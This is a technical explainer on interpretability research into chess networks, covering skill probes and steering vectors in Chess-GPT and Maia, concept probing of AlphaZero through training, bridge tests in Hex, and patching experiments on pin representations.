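A player's Elo rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, by a larger amount if the result was unexpected. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is

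$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

In the Elo system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%, and a player rated 500 points above has an expected score of 95%. Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) reports an average Lichess rating of 1525, with 10% of players above 2000.

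The first Maia models were nine networks, each trained on 12 million human games from a different 100-point rating range, from 1100 to 1900. Each network predicted moves best for players rated close to its own range. The 1900 network predicted 52.9% of moves by players at its own level but only 46% of those by players rated around 1100. The 1100 network peaked at 50.8%, on players rated around 1200. These two networks chose the same move in 65% of positions, so the difference in skill level changed the predicted move in only about a third of them.

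Without the ratings, the best prediction of a move $m$ after transcript $s$ is an average over possible skill levels $k$:

$$P(m \mid s) = \sum_k P(k \mid s)\, P(m \mid s, k).$$

Training on human games thus rewards a network for estimating $P(k \mid s)$, although nobody asks it for a rating.

### Reading skill from Chess-GPT

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's exact rating from activations between turns 25 and 35, since earlier moves give little evidence of skill. The probe was off by 150 points on average, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network.

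This was a weak test because most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900. Always guessing 1725 would be off by at most 175 points in those games. The players are also hard to tell apart, since a player rated 1700 can expect to score 24% against one rated 1900. A rating also doesn't describe a single game. *Chess Rating Estimation from Moves and Clock Times Using a CNN-LSTM* (2024) points out that a rating belongs to a player after many games, and that individual moves don't have one.

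Karvonen therefore switched to classification, training the probe to separate players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right in 90.5% of cases on the 16-layer network and 88.6% on the 8-layer one. Probes on untrained copies of the networks reached 69.3% and 70.2%, so even an untrained network's activations contain some information about skill, perhaps because they reflect the choice of opening. The difference of about 20 percentage points is good evidence that training adds information about skill. But the task leaves out the middle of the scale, where most of the games are, so it provides little evidence of how finely the networks distinguish typical players.

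The skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, whereas the board could be read most accurately about three quarters of the way through the network. Karvonen suggests that the network estimates skill in parallel with computing the board and a set of possible moves, and that the skill estimate influences which of those moves it finally chooses. The difference between layers is weak evidence for this, because skill probes on the untrained networks also became more accurate in deeper layers, which Karvonen could not explain.

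### Adding and subtracting skill

To test whether the network uses its estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, again between turns 25 and 35. The difference between the averages is a skill vector,

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{strong}} - \bar{x}_{\text{weak}},$$

which he added to or subtracted from the activations at several layers, for every character of the transcript. He kept the changes small enough that over 98% of moves remained legal. The network then played 5,000 games per condition against the weakest setting of Stockfish, either from the normal starting position or after 20 random moves. The table gives its score, with draws counting as half a win.

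| Network and start | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

When Karvonen's scores for the 16-layer network are converted with the Elo formula, adding the vector gained about 23 points in games from the normal start and about 230 in games from the random start. Subtracting it lost about 490 points in games from the normal start. These figures are rough, especially for the random start, where one side may already be winning when the network takes over.

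The large loss in performance is the least informative of the three results, because many disturbances would make a network play worse without causing it to make illegal moves. Improvements are harder to produce by accident. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would have helped show how much of the loss is specific to skill.

Karvonen attributes the larger gain after random moves to the network predicting what the players would do. Players who open with 20 random moves look very weak, so continuing their game accurately means playing badly. His skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, which is consistent with this explanation, although a probe trained on real games might classify any sufficiently strange transcript that way. Adding the vector raises the skill estimate again, and the network plays more like a competent player.

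In games from the normal starting position, the network's estimate of player skill needs less correction. Players in the training games had an average rating of 1690, which Karvonen considers higher than the network's own ability. By default, the network therefore already imitates players at least as good as itself, and raising its estimate of their skill cannot give it knowledge it lacks.

A network's usual results can thus understate its ability. After random moves, the 16-layer network scored 16.7%, but with the same weights it scored 43.2% once Karvonen shifted its activations. The gain from the normal start was small, which suggests that the network has only modest unused skill in ordinary games. It is unclear why the improved score after random moves remained well below the score from the normal start. Chess-GPT may track unfamiliar positions less accurately, as other networks trained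 on human games do, and a skill vector might not fix that.

Karvonen also built a skill vector from the probe's directions. Adding it after a random start raised the 16-layer network's score to 42.2%, nearly as much as the difference of averages did, but the 8-layer network reached only 24.7%.

### What a network encodes when it plays weakly

Maia-2, a successor to the nine separate networks, receives the players' ratings as input. Researchers can therefore change the rating while keeping the position and the weights fixed, which is impossible with Chess-GPT because its only evidence of skill is the moves themselves. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, describe a convolutional network that first processes the board without any information about skill. Two transformer blocks then combine its output with learned vectors $e_a$ and $e_o$ for the active player's and the opponent's rating.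 These vectors change the queries, which help to determine how much weight an attention head gives to each part of its input:

$$Q^{*} = Q + (e_a \oplus e_o)\,W^{*},$$

where $\oplus$ joins the two vectors end to end and $W^{*}$ is a table of learned weights. Changing the player's own rating alters up to 22% of Maia-2's predicted moves, and changing the opponent's alters up to 6%.

At a low rating setting, Maia-2 could stop encoding threats and tactics, or it could still encode them but use them differently. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities using 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting and plays the best move at higher ones. A blunder here is a move that lowers the winning probability by more than 10 percentage points.

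Linear probes were trained for 172 yes/no concepts that can be determined from the current board without search, such as "the opponent's knight forks two valuable pieces" or "more opponents attack my piece on e5 than I have defenders". Average accuracy was about 96% after both blocks and hardly changed with the rating. Probes trained on activations from the highest rating setting were still about 93% accurate on activations from the lowest.

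Some of this stability comes from Maia-2's design. The convolutional network processes the board before the ratings enter, and the residual stream carries the network's output past both blocks, so any concept that is easy to read at that stage will probably stay readable at any rating. Tang and colleagues also found that the rating had little effect on concepts close to the rules, such as whether the player can capture a queen. But when they probed for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position after the skill-dependent blocks, accuracy rose with the rating. Jiao and colleagues' list of concepts contains no such evaluations, and they acknowledge that it leaves out planning over several moves. Their result therefore covers the simpler facts that a strong player needs, and the harder judgements may well depend on the rating.

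### Recovering the stronger moves

Jiao and colleagues next tested whether the best move could be found from Maia-2's activations at low ratings. They froze all of Maia-2 except its output layer, which holds 8.2% of the parameters and computes a weighted sum for each move. They retrained this layer separately for each of 71 concepts and tested each version on new positions where its concept mattered.

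In another experiment, they left all the weights unchanged and used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on the MLP output of the second block. For each concept, they multiplied the activations of up to 20 related features by a factor between 2 and 20. The table shows how often the network chose the best move.

| Rating setting | Original network | Random features amplified | Related features amplified | Output layer retrained |
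|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The original network's score of 14.4% is low because the researchers selected positions that it gets wrong at its lowest setting. The rise to 82.8% is still large, and it does not depend on training with low-rating activations, since output layers trained only on activations from the highest setting reached 80.0% in the same band.

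It is less clear how much of this was available to the original network. Each new output layer was trained only on positions where its concept was present and the best move dealt with it. If the concept is an under-defended opposing piece on e5, for instance, the right move captures on e5, so an output layer could improve a great deal by favouring every move to that square. Its training would then have given it a hint about where to look, which a player in a game does not get. When Jiao and colleagues tested the new layers on positions chosen for other concepts, the new layers did worse on average than the original output layer at every setting above 1200. The researchers interpret this as a sign that each layer uses one specific concept, but a learned preference for certain squares would produce the same pattern. Retraining the output layer on activations from before the two skill-dependent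 blocks would show how much the selection of positions contributes.

Feature steering avoids part of this problem because the original output layer still chooses the move. It cut the blunder rate from 52.5% to 32.1% in the settings where Maia-2 had missed the best move, while the accuracy of the concept probes changed by less than one percentage point. It also worked much better than the autoencoder edits that Davis and colleagues tried on their chess network, although they were trying to remove a particular piece, which is harder. The comparison with random features is weaker than it looks because most features in a sparse code are zero for any given position, so multiplying them by 20 changes nothing. Features that are active in the position but unrelated to the concept would be a stricter control.

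Jiao and colleagues conclude that a low rating mainly changes how Maia-2 uses the concepts it encodes, though they don't claim this is the only mechanism. Their strongest evidence is that steering recovers a bit over a third of the gap between the lowest and highest rating bands.

### Attention heads at different ratings

Maia-3, the newer network that treats each square as a token, receives the rating in a simpler form. Monroe and colleagues gave it two learned vectors, one for a rating of 0 and one for a rating of 5000, far above any human. A rating $k$ in between is a mixture of the two,

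$$e_k = \frac{5000-k}{5000}\, e_{\text{weak}} + \frac{k}{5000}\, e_{\text{strong}},$$

so raising the rating moves the input along a straight line.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied which attention heads matter at different points on that line. The network has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 heads each. Litman removed the output of one head at a time, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed before the softmax. If $m_l$ is the total size of these changes for the heads in layer $l$, the average depth of the heads that matter is

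$$\mathrm{COM} = \frac{\sum_l l\, m_l}{\sum_l m_l},$$

which Litman calls the causal centre of mass.

The main test used forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. The table gives the change in average depth between ratings of 700 and 2500. The figures for forks come from positions where the fork was the network's top choice at every rating.

| Forking piece | Fork | Best other move | Blunder that loses a piece |
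|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | +0.52 layers | +0.22 | +0.21 |
| Bishop | +0.55 | +0.23 | +0.25 |
| Knight | +0.88 | +0.29 | +0.32 |
| Rook | +0.52 | +0.26 | +0.22 |

For all four pieces, the average depth of the fork computation rose at each of the 18 steps. Much of the increase came early, and for knight forks more than half of it had occurred by a rating of 1100.

Growing confidence in good moves cannot explain the shift, because blunders also moved deeper even though their probability fell by a third or more. Litman also found the shift without removing any heads, by applying the output step after each layer. A fork reached 75% of its final score later in the network when the rating was higher.

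The early heads keep working as the rating rises. Head 8 in layer 2 contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. Two later heads, in layers 5 and 7, contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700, and at 2500 they accounted for 30% of the total effect. The layer 5 head attends along knight moves, often towards squares from which a knight could fork two valuable pieces. Growth in the later heads raises the average depth. For example, if a head in layer 2 always contributes 0.6 and a head in layer 5 grows from 0.1 to 0.6, the average rises from 2.4 to 3.5.

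Litman used the absolute size of each change, so the measure does not distinguish heads that promote a move from heads that suppress it. At higher ratings, the deeper heads may well suppress blunders. The main results also come from a single network of 23 million parameters, though Litman reports that early tests on a smaller and a larger version look similar.

At a low rating, Maia-3 still uses its early fork head, but its later, more specialised heads contribute much less. This resembles Jiao and colleagues' account of Maia-2, but Litman did not measure whether the later layers still encode the fork when their heads contribute little. Training probes for forks at each layer and rating would test this.

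## Chess concepts in AlphaZero and when they are learned

AlphaZero's input shows the board from the side of the player to move and lists that player's pieces first, so it already provides even the mine/yours encoding. The network still has to judge the position, such as which pieces are in danger, whether a king is safe and who is likely to win. AlphaZero trained without human games, and McGrath and colleagues investigated whether its activations nevertheless contain the concepts that human players use for such judgements.

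### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero's network is a chain of 20 residual blocks. Each block outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations. From the second block on, block $d$ computes

$$z^{d} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z^{d-1} + g^{d}(z^{d-1})\big),$$

where $z^{d-1}$ is the previous block's output and $g^d$ consists of two convolutions, each of which reaches only the neighbouring squares, so these blocks carry information at most two squares further each. The policy and value outputs follow the last block. The policy output gives scores for 4,672 moves (73 types of move from each of the 64 squares).

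Training starts from random weights, so the first self-play games are random. AlphaZero runs 800 search simulations for each move. Each training step adjusts the weights using 4,096 positions from recent games, and every 1,000 steps the updated network replaces the one used for self-play. McGrath and colleagues trained the network for a million steps and saved copies of it, called checkpoints, during training.

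### Turning a concept into a probe

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function $c(z^0)$ that assigns a number to a position $z^0$. For example, "has the bishop pair" is 1 if the player to move has bishops on both light and dark squares, and 0 otherwise.

They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, an older version of the engine whose evaluation adds up hand-written terms, and programmed another 116 themselves.

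| Concept | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Stockfish 8 | How many squares the pieces attack |
| King safety | Stockfish 8 | Attackers near the king, the pawns sheltering it and similar factors |
| Threats | Stockfish 8 | Undefended pieces, pawns that can advance to attack a stronger piece, and so on |
| Total score | Stockfish 8 | The evaluation of the whole position |
| Knight fork | Custom | Whether an unpinned knight attacks two pieces from among rooks, queen and king |
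| Mate threat | Custom | Whether the opponent could give checkmate at once if it were their turn |

Stockfish computes many of its terms for each player and as a difference between the players. It also computes separate versions for the middle game and the endgame, and a weighted mixture of the two. The 93 concepts are therefore far from independent. Some may not vary at all. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which also uses Stockfish's terms to study a chess transformer, reports that the endgame versions of the queen and space terms are zero in every position.

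The positions come from 100,000 randomly chosen games in the archive of the chess publisher ChessBase. After removing duplicates, McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 positions to train each probe and 30,000 to test it. For yes/no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which left 50,363 training positions for the rarest concept. They used the same positions for every checkpoint, so a change in a probe's score must come from the network. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) applies the same method to smaller versions of chess. It takes its positions from self-play because no archive of human games exists for these versions.

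A probe predicts the concept as a weighted sum of a block's activations, $w \cdot z^d + b$. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(w \cdot z_n^d + b - c(z_n^0)\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|,$$

leaving out a similar penalty on $b$. The first term is the average squared error over $N$ positions. The second penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero, which makes the probe sparse. Without such a penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could easily fit accidents in the training positions. For yes/no concepts, the weighted sum first passes through a sigmoid function, which converts it into a probability.

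McGrath and colleagues score the numerical concepts by

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat c_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar c)^2},$$

where $c_m$ is the true value in test position $m$, $\hat c_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes/no concepts they rescale accuracy in the same way, so 50% counts as 0 and 90% as 0.8.

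### What, when and where

For each concept, McGrath and colleagues trained a new probe at every block of every checkpoint. They plotted the scores on a grid with training steps on one axis and network depth on the other. They call these grids "what-when-where plots" because each one shows when in training a concept becomes readable and in which blocks.

In the plot for Stockfish's total score, for example, $r^2$ is very low at every depth early in training. It starts to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards it exceeds 0.75 after block 10. It levels off at about 128,000 steps. An $r^2$ of 0.75 means the probe's squared errors are a quarter of those from always guessing the average, so its typical error is half a standard deviation.

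Two edges of each plot serve as baselines. At depth 0, the probe uses the raw input, and at training step 0, it uses activations from a network with random weights. The second baseline matters because even a random network turns the 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations, which can make a concept easier to fit.

As a further control, McGrath and colleagues trained probes to predict random numbers, and these probes scored zero everywhere. This rules out overfitting but little else, since no probe could predict fresh random numbers for new positions. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), which studies AlphaZero in the board game Hex, uses a harder control that consistently rearranges the cells of every board, so the probe still has something to learn.

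As for the comparison with the raw input, each block works only from the output of the previous one, so the data processing inequality applies:

$$I(c;\, z^0) \ge I(c;\, z^d).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. The network can lose information about a concept but never add any. Information can also be present but unusable to a viewer, as in an encrypted photograph, which contains all the information in the original.

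Whether a bishop can capture a queen depends on where both pieces stand and whether the squares between them are empty. The raw input contains this information, but no weighted sum of the input can express the combination. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, can detect the possible capture once a block of the network has computed it. A rise in $r^2$ therefore measures how much more of the concept has become available to a linear probe.

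### Concepts that the probes find and miss

In many of the plots, scores are low for the raw input and the untrained network, and they often stay low until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rise quickly with depth and level off at around block 10. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks either choose a move or compute something not on their list of concepts.

Probes for check, for captures of the opponent's queen and for Stockfish's threats become more accurate over the first few blocks, which fits the network's design because information about a distant bishop takes several blocks to cross the board. Accuracy for mate threats rises throughout the network. The network must consider the opponent's possible next move to detect a mate threat, so McGrath and colleagues see this as evidence that it looks at least one move ahead.

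Sparse probes predict Stockfish's overall threats term less well than the specific concepts of capturing a queen or threatening mate. The network may weigh threats differently from Stockfish, or spread the information over more activations than a sparse probe can use. The probes predict some other concepts badly everywhere, especially those about pawns, such as the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their bishop. The sparsity penalty may also explain this, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces, and a probe needs weights for all the squares where they might stand.

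Material, the simplest concept on the list, shows how much the penalty can affect the probes' results. A player's material is the total value of their pieces, counting 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. This total is a weighted sum of the input, and the probes recover it at every depth and checkpoint. The difference between the two players' totals is also a weighted sum of the input, but the probes can read it only after training, and more accurately in deeper blocks.

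A rough calculation shows why. To get the difference exactly from the input, a probe needs a weight for each kind of piece on each square, and the absolute values of these weights add up to 2,656. With the smallest $\lambda$ that McGrath and colleagues tried, 0.003, the penalty is about 8. Always guessing the average would give a lower loss than that, unless the difference has a standard deviation of nearly three pawns or more. One player's total varies much more over a game, so the penalty matters less. A low score for the raw input can therefore mean that a concept is spread over many numbers, and a higher score later can mean that the network has stored it more compactly.

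In well-trained networks, linear probe scores for threats, material and imbalance (a term that compares which kinds of pieces each player has) peak in the early blocks and then fall sharply. Researchers who examine only the last layer would miss this information. The network may discard it after using it for other computations, or may change it into a form that a linear probe cannot read.

Most of the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score seem to reflect a real difference between Stockfish's and AlphaZero's evaluations. McGrath and colleagues looked at the worst 0.05% of predictions, about 15 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. These positions are typically halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's search continues until an exchange is over, so its evaluation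 can ignore the queen's capture. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for what comes next.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the probes measure only correlation, so a probe for king safety might detect something else that tends to occur with it. There is also no particular value of $r^2$ above which a network can be said to represent a concept. Changing one concept at a time is difficult in chess too. If a threatened queen is the only piece shielding its king from check, moving the queen to safety also puts the king in check, so two concepts change. Intervening on the activations avoids this problem but carries the usual risk of making them unnatural.

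### Material before king safety

Since the probes do not show how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's own evaluation, McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the value output $v$ from the concepts:

$$\hat v = \tanh\big(w \cdot c(z^0) + b\big),$$

where $c(z^0)$ is now a list of several concept values and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. They fitted new weights for each checkpoint, so the weights show which concepts go with a high evaluation at each stage of training.

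The first analysis used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the relative piece values given in chess books. The second analysis used six Stockfish terms, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable.

| Training steps | Change |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space are the first terms with weights clearly different from zero |
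| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility start to have a detectable weight |
| 10,000–30,000 | The network learns most of what it will use about material |
| About 32,000 | The weights of king safety, threats and mobility grow substantially, and many concepts become readable |
| 25,000–60,000 | Standard opening moves become the network's favourites |
| About 128,000 | Piece values settle |

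Material is the main predictor early in training, and the subtler concepts catch up later. Space ends up with a fairly low weight and imbalance with almost none, which fits the finding that probes cannot recover imbalance from the last block. The weights should be interpreted cautiously because the terms overlap. A player with more pieces usually has more mobility too, so each weight measures only what its term adds to the others. The exact timing also depends on the training settings, such as how often the updated network replaces the one generating the self-play games.

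Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, came to a similar view after looking at 100 games between each pair of successive checkpoints. He did this before seeing the other results. He judged that the network had only a crude grasp of material after 16,000 steps and had largely mastered it after 32,000. The 32,000-step version won all 100 games between the two. He thought the 64,000-step version understood king safety better, and that the 128,000-step version was better at telling which attacks would succeed.

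Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learns tactics before long-term strategy. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had the checkpoints play from ten tactical and ten quiet openings that he selected. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the network gained 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. Both differences fit Kramnik's suspicion, but with only ten openings of each kind, they could easily result from the choice of openings.

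### Repeating the experiment

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run that started from different random weights. The plots were very similar, so the order in which these concepts appear is not specific to one run.

AlphaZero's weights are not public, so other researchers cannot check the results directly. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, applied the method to open Leela networks with almost the same 20-block design. They trained probes on 12 checkpoints for eight concepts, with random labels as a control. They report a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero plots, though they compared the plots without calculating a measure of agreement. The networks first learned to represent whether the player to move is in check, and soon afterwards whether either queen is under threat.

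### Openings in training and in history

AlphaZero's choice of openings did not develop in the same way as that of human players. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy,

$$H = -\sum_m p(m) \log_2 p(m),$$

where $p(m)$ is the probability of move $m$. White has 20 possible first moves, so the entropy is 4.32 bits if all are equally likely. The last column of the table converts each entropy into the number of equally likely moves that would produce it.

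| First moves | Entropy in bits | Equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's policy before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero's policy after a million steps, average of three runs | 2.86 | 7.3 |
| Recorded human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the twentieth century | 1.87 | 3.7 |

AlphaZero began by playing every opening move and narrowed its choice during training, whereas early human players almost always opened with e4 and later players gradually added alternatives. The comparison is limited because the archive of human games has only 135 from before 1800, and because human history reflects many players who could read about each other's games, while each training run follows a single developing strategy. Some of AlphaZero's remaining variety also comes from its self-play procedure, which adds random noise and, for the first thirty plies, chooses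 randomly among the moves that the search favours.

Different runs also settled on different moves. After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, the Ruy Lopez opening, Black's main replies are a6 and Nf6, the Berlin defence. Many players today consider them equally good. Two of four AlphaZero runs gave a6 a probability of 86% or more, and the other two gave Nf6 at least 89%. Human players long considered the Berlin slightly inferior and only recently came to appreciate it, partly through Kramnik's games. The runs that preferred it had no comparable delay, and in the one that McGrath and colleagues traced in detail, the policy adopted it after around 100,000 steps.

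### Factors without names

To look for features outside their list of concepts, McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation. It approximates a block's activations by

$$\hat Z \approx \Omega F, \qquad \Omega \ge 0,\; F \ge 0,$$

where each row of $\hat Z$ holds the 256 activations at one square of one position. The 36 rows of $F$ are factors shared by all positions, and $\Omega$ contains the amount of each factor at each square. Unlike most sparse autoencoders, this method shortens the list, from 256 numbers to 36. Because each square has its own amounts, researchers can draw a factor on the board.

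In the first block, one factor marks the squares that the player's pieces can reach by moving up to three squares in one diagonal direction. Similar factors in later blocks cover longer moves, which is consistent with the gradual improvement of the probes for threats. A factor in the third block appears to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would be useful for working out exchanges.

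The 20 blocks have 720 factors in total, and most of those in the later blocks remain unexplained. This may be because the number of factors is wrong, or because the activations at a square in those blocks no longer describe what is happening on or around it. McGrath and colleagues based their descriptions on drawings of 50 random positions, and say an interpretation needs quantitative testing before it can be considered definitive.

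### Concept probes in Chess960

Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game, so memorised openings are of little use. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used it in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* to test whether concept probes depend on familiar positions. They studied the largest of Ruoss and colleagues' searchless networks, which is much weaker at Chess960 than at standard chess.

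The standard positions came from a published test suite in which experts had assigned each position to a strategic theme. Lomasov and colleagues added 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six themes, and had players rated above 2200 label them. They used two linear probes. One was a logistic regression. The other, a "concept vector", uses a method adapted from *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* to search for a direction along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on standard chess. Chance accuracy is 50%.

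| Concept | Concept vector, standard | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 77.2% | 70.4% |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 72.9% | 63.3% |
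| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 72.6% |

Every score falls, by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. These drops are mostly smaller than the "10-20%" in the paper's abstract, and the probes stay well above chance. A third probe, a small neural network that combines the activations of all tokens, is less accurate on both kinds of chess, and its accuracy falls by 5 to 10 points.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding. But the drop in accuracy on Chess960 could also come from the probes, which may have learned features that accompany a theme in standard positions and are absent in Chess960. The two sets of positions also have different sources and annotators. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did even worse, possibly because they had so few examples. Lomasov and colleagues report no results for the raw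 input or an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy on either kind of chess depends on what the network has learned.

Accuracy also fell with depth, from 70–85% in layers 2 to 5 to 50–65% in layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues describe this as a drift towards "alien" representations, but the network's task suggests a simpler explanation. Both linear probes use the final token, from which the network predicts the win percentage of a candidate move, and near the output that token no longer has to encode the position. The third probe used all tokens and showed a similar decline, but it was too inaccurate to show which explanation is right. McGrath and colleagues' plots also show a decline in the later blocks for threats and material, while most of their other concepts remain readable.

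## Testing whether chess concepts are used, and extracting new ones

Concept regression, which McGrath and colleagues applied to AlphaZero, can show that a network's activations contain information about king safety, but the network might not use that information to choose its moves. Researchers who edit a network's encoded board can work out from the rules which moves should be legal, but no rule determines how to respond to an unsafe king, so it is harder to predict how a network that uses the concept would play. One solution is to construct positions in which any player who ignores the concept loses.

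### Bridges in Hex

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues constructed such positions for the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of pieces, and White tries to connect the left and right edges. Pieces never move or leave the board, and one player always wins.

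The simplest of the study's nine concepts is the bridge, two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them that each touch both pieces. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are effectively connected.

To test AlphaZero on bridges, the researchers placed a black bridge at a random spot, connected its two ends to Black's edges, and added white chains leading up to it from both sides. White then fills one of the bridge's two empty cells. Black wins by filling the other and loses otherwise. The researchers made 100 boards like this for each concept and ran them through 21 checkpoints of a network trained on a 9×9 board.

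They also trained linear probes for the same concepts and subtracted the accuracy that probes reach when every board's cells are rearranged in the same way. This difference should be zero on the raw input, because a linear probe can rearrange its weights to match. A positive difference in a later layer therefore reflects something the network has computed.

About halfway through training, AlphaZero's play began to pass more of the tests, first with its search and later with the policy alone. Probe accuracy began to rise after that, and test results and probe accuracy both levelled off near the end. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search finds a concept first, and that the network learns the concept as it is trained to match the search.

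The test may partly explain this order. Black's correct reply completes a winning chain, so a search that applies the rules can find it by trying it, without any concept of a bridge. The network may also have gained this knowledge earlier than the probes suggest. The policy's score for the correct move began to rise relative to other moves before AlphaZero passed more tests, so the network had already learned something useful.

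Two of the nine concepts concern cells that a player should never fill because they can no longer affect the result. At the end of training, AlphaZero still filled such cells in 25% of the tests. This may be because a wasted move doesn't change the outcome of a game that is already decided.

The researchers acknowledge that a network could pass all the tests for the other seven concepts just by blocking any opponent who is about to complete a chain. Success rates differed between concepts, which is evidence against a single habit explaining them all, but the differences were small. The study also did not check whether AlphaZero plays wrongly on the same boards where the probe misses the concept. A match would have linked the encoded concept to the moves more closely than the order of events does.

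### Changing the encoding of a pin

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 study, tested this link directly by intervening on the largest of Ruoss and colleagues' searchless chess networks (270 million parameters). The concept was the absolute pin, in which a piece shields its own king from an opposing bishop, rook or queen and so cannot legally leave the line between them.

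A pinned piece often cannot carry out its threats, so pins affect more than that piece's own moves. For example, Jiao and colleagues count a bishop's fork only if the bishop is not pinned.

A linear probe identified pins from the network's activations much better than probes trained on piece positions alone, on an untrained network or with random labels. The researchers then calculated a pin direction the same way Karvonen calculated the skill vector, by subtracting the average activations without a pin from the average with one. Shifting the activations along this direction during a run changed the network's predicted win percentages. Two controls weakened this evidence that the network uses its encoding of pins, although it would be good evidence by the standards of many interpretability studies.

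For the first control, the researchers edited the activations along a "placebo" direction for a broader geometric concept, a king being in line with a rook, bishop or queen. This edit had a larger effect than a pin edit of the same size. The two directions were almost perpendicular, so the placebo's effect did not come from a large overlap with the pin direction.

A king in line with an opposing rook may be in danger even without a pin, so the network might well use the alignment too. The placebo result therefore shows that a large change in the output is not specific to pins, but not that the network ignores them. A comparison with random vectors would not have revealed this lack of specificity.

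The second control measured how often the pin edit changed the recommended move, which is the candidate with the highest predicted win percentage. The edit changed this move much less often than it changed the win-percentage bin. If the network's 128 bins are equally wide, each covers only about 0.8 percentage points, so a small shift is enough to change the bin.

For example, suppose White has a bishop on b5, and Black has a knight on c6 and a king on e8, with d7 empty. The knight is pinned, so if it is the only piece guarding a black pawn on e5, White can capture the pawn safely. Removing the pin from the network's activations should make the network rate that capture as bad.

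| White's candidate move | Before the edit | Edit that shifts every move | Edit that removes the pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture on e5 | 68% | 63% | 45% |
| Castle | 60% | 55% | 60% |
| Quiet pawn move | 57% | 52% | 57% |

The first edit changes all three bins, but the recommended move is still to capture on e5. The second changes only one bin, and the recommended move becomes castling. An experimenter who counted changed bins would rate the first edit as more effective.

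A convincing result would look like the last column. The evaluation would fall for moves that depend on the pin and stay about the same for others, and a placebo edit of the same size would not produce this pattern. Researchers could also estimate how much each move's evaluation should change by running the network on a real position without the pin, for example one with the bishop on c4.

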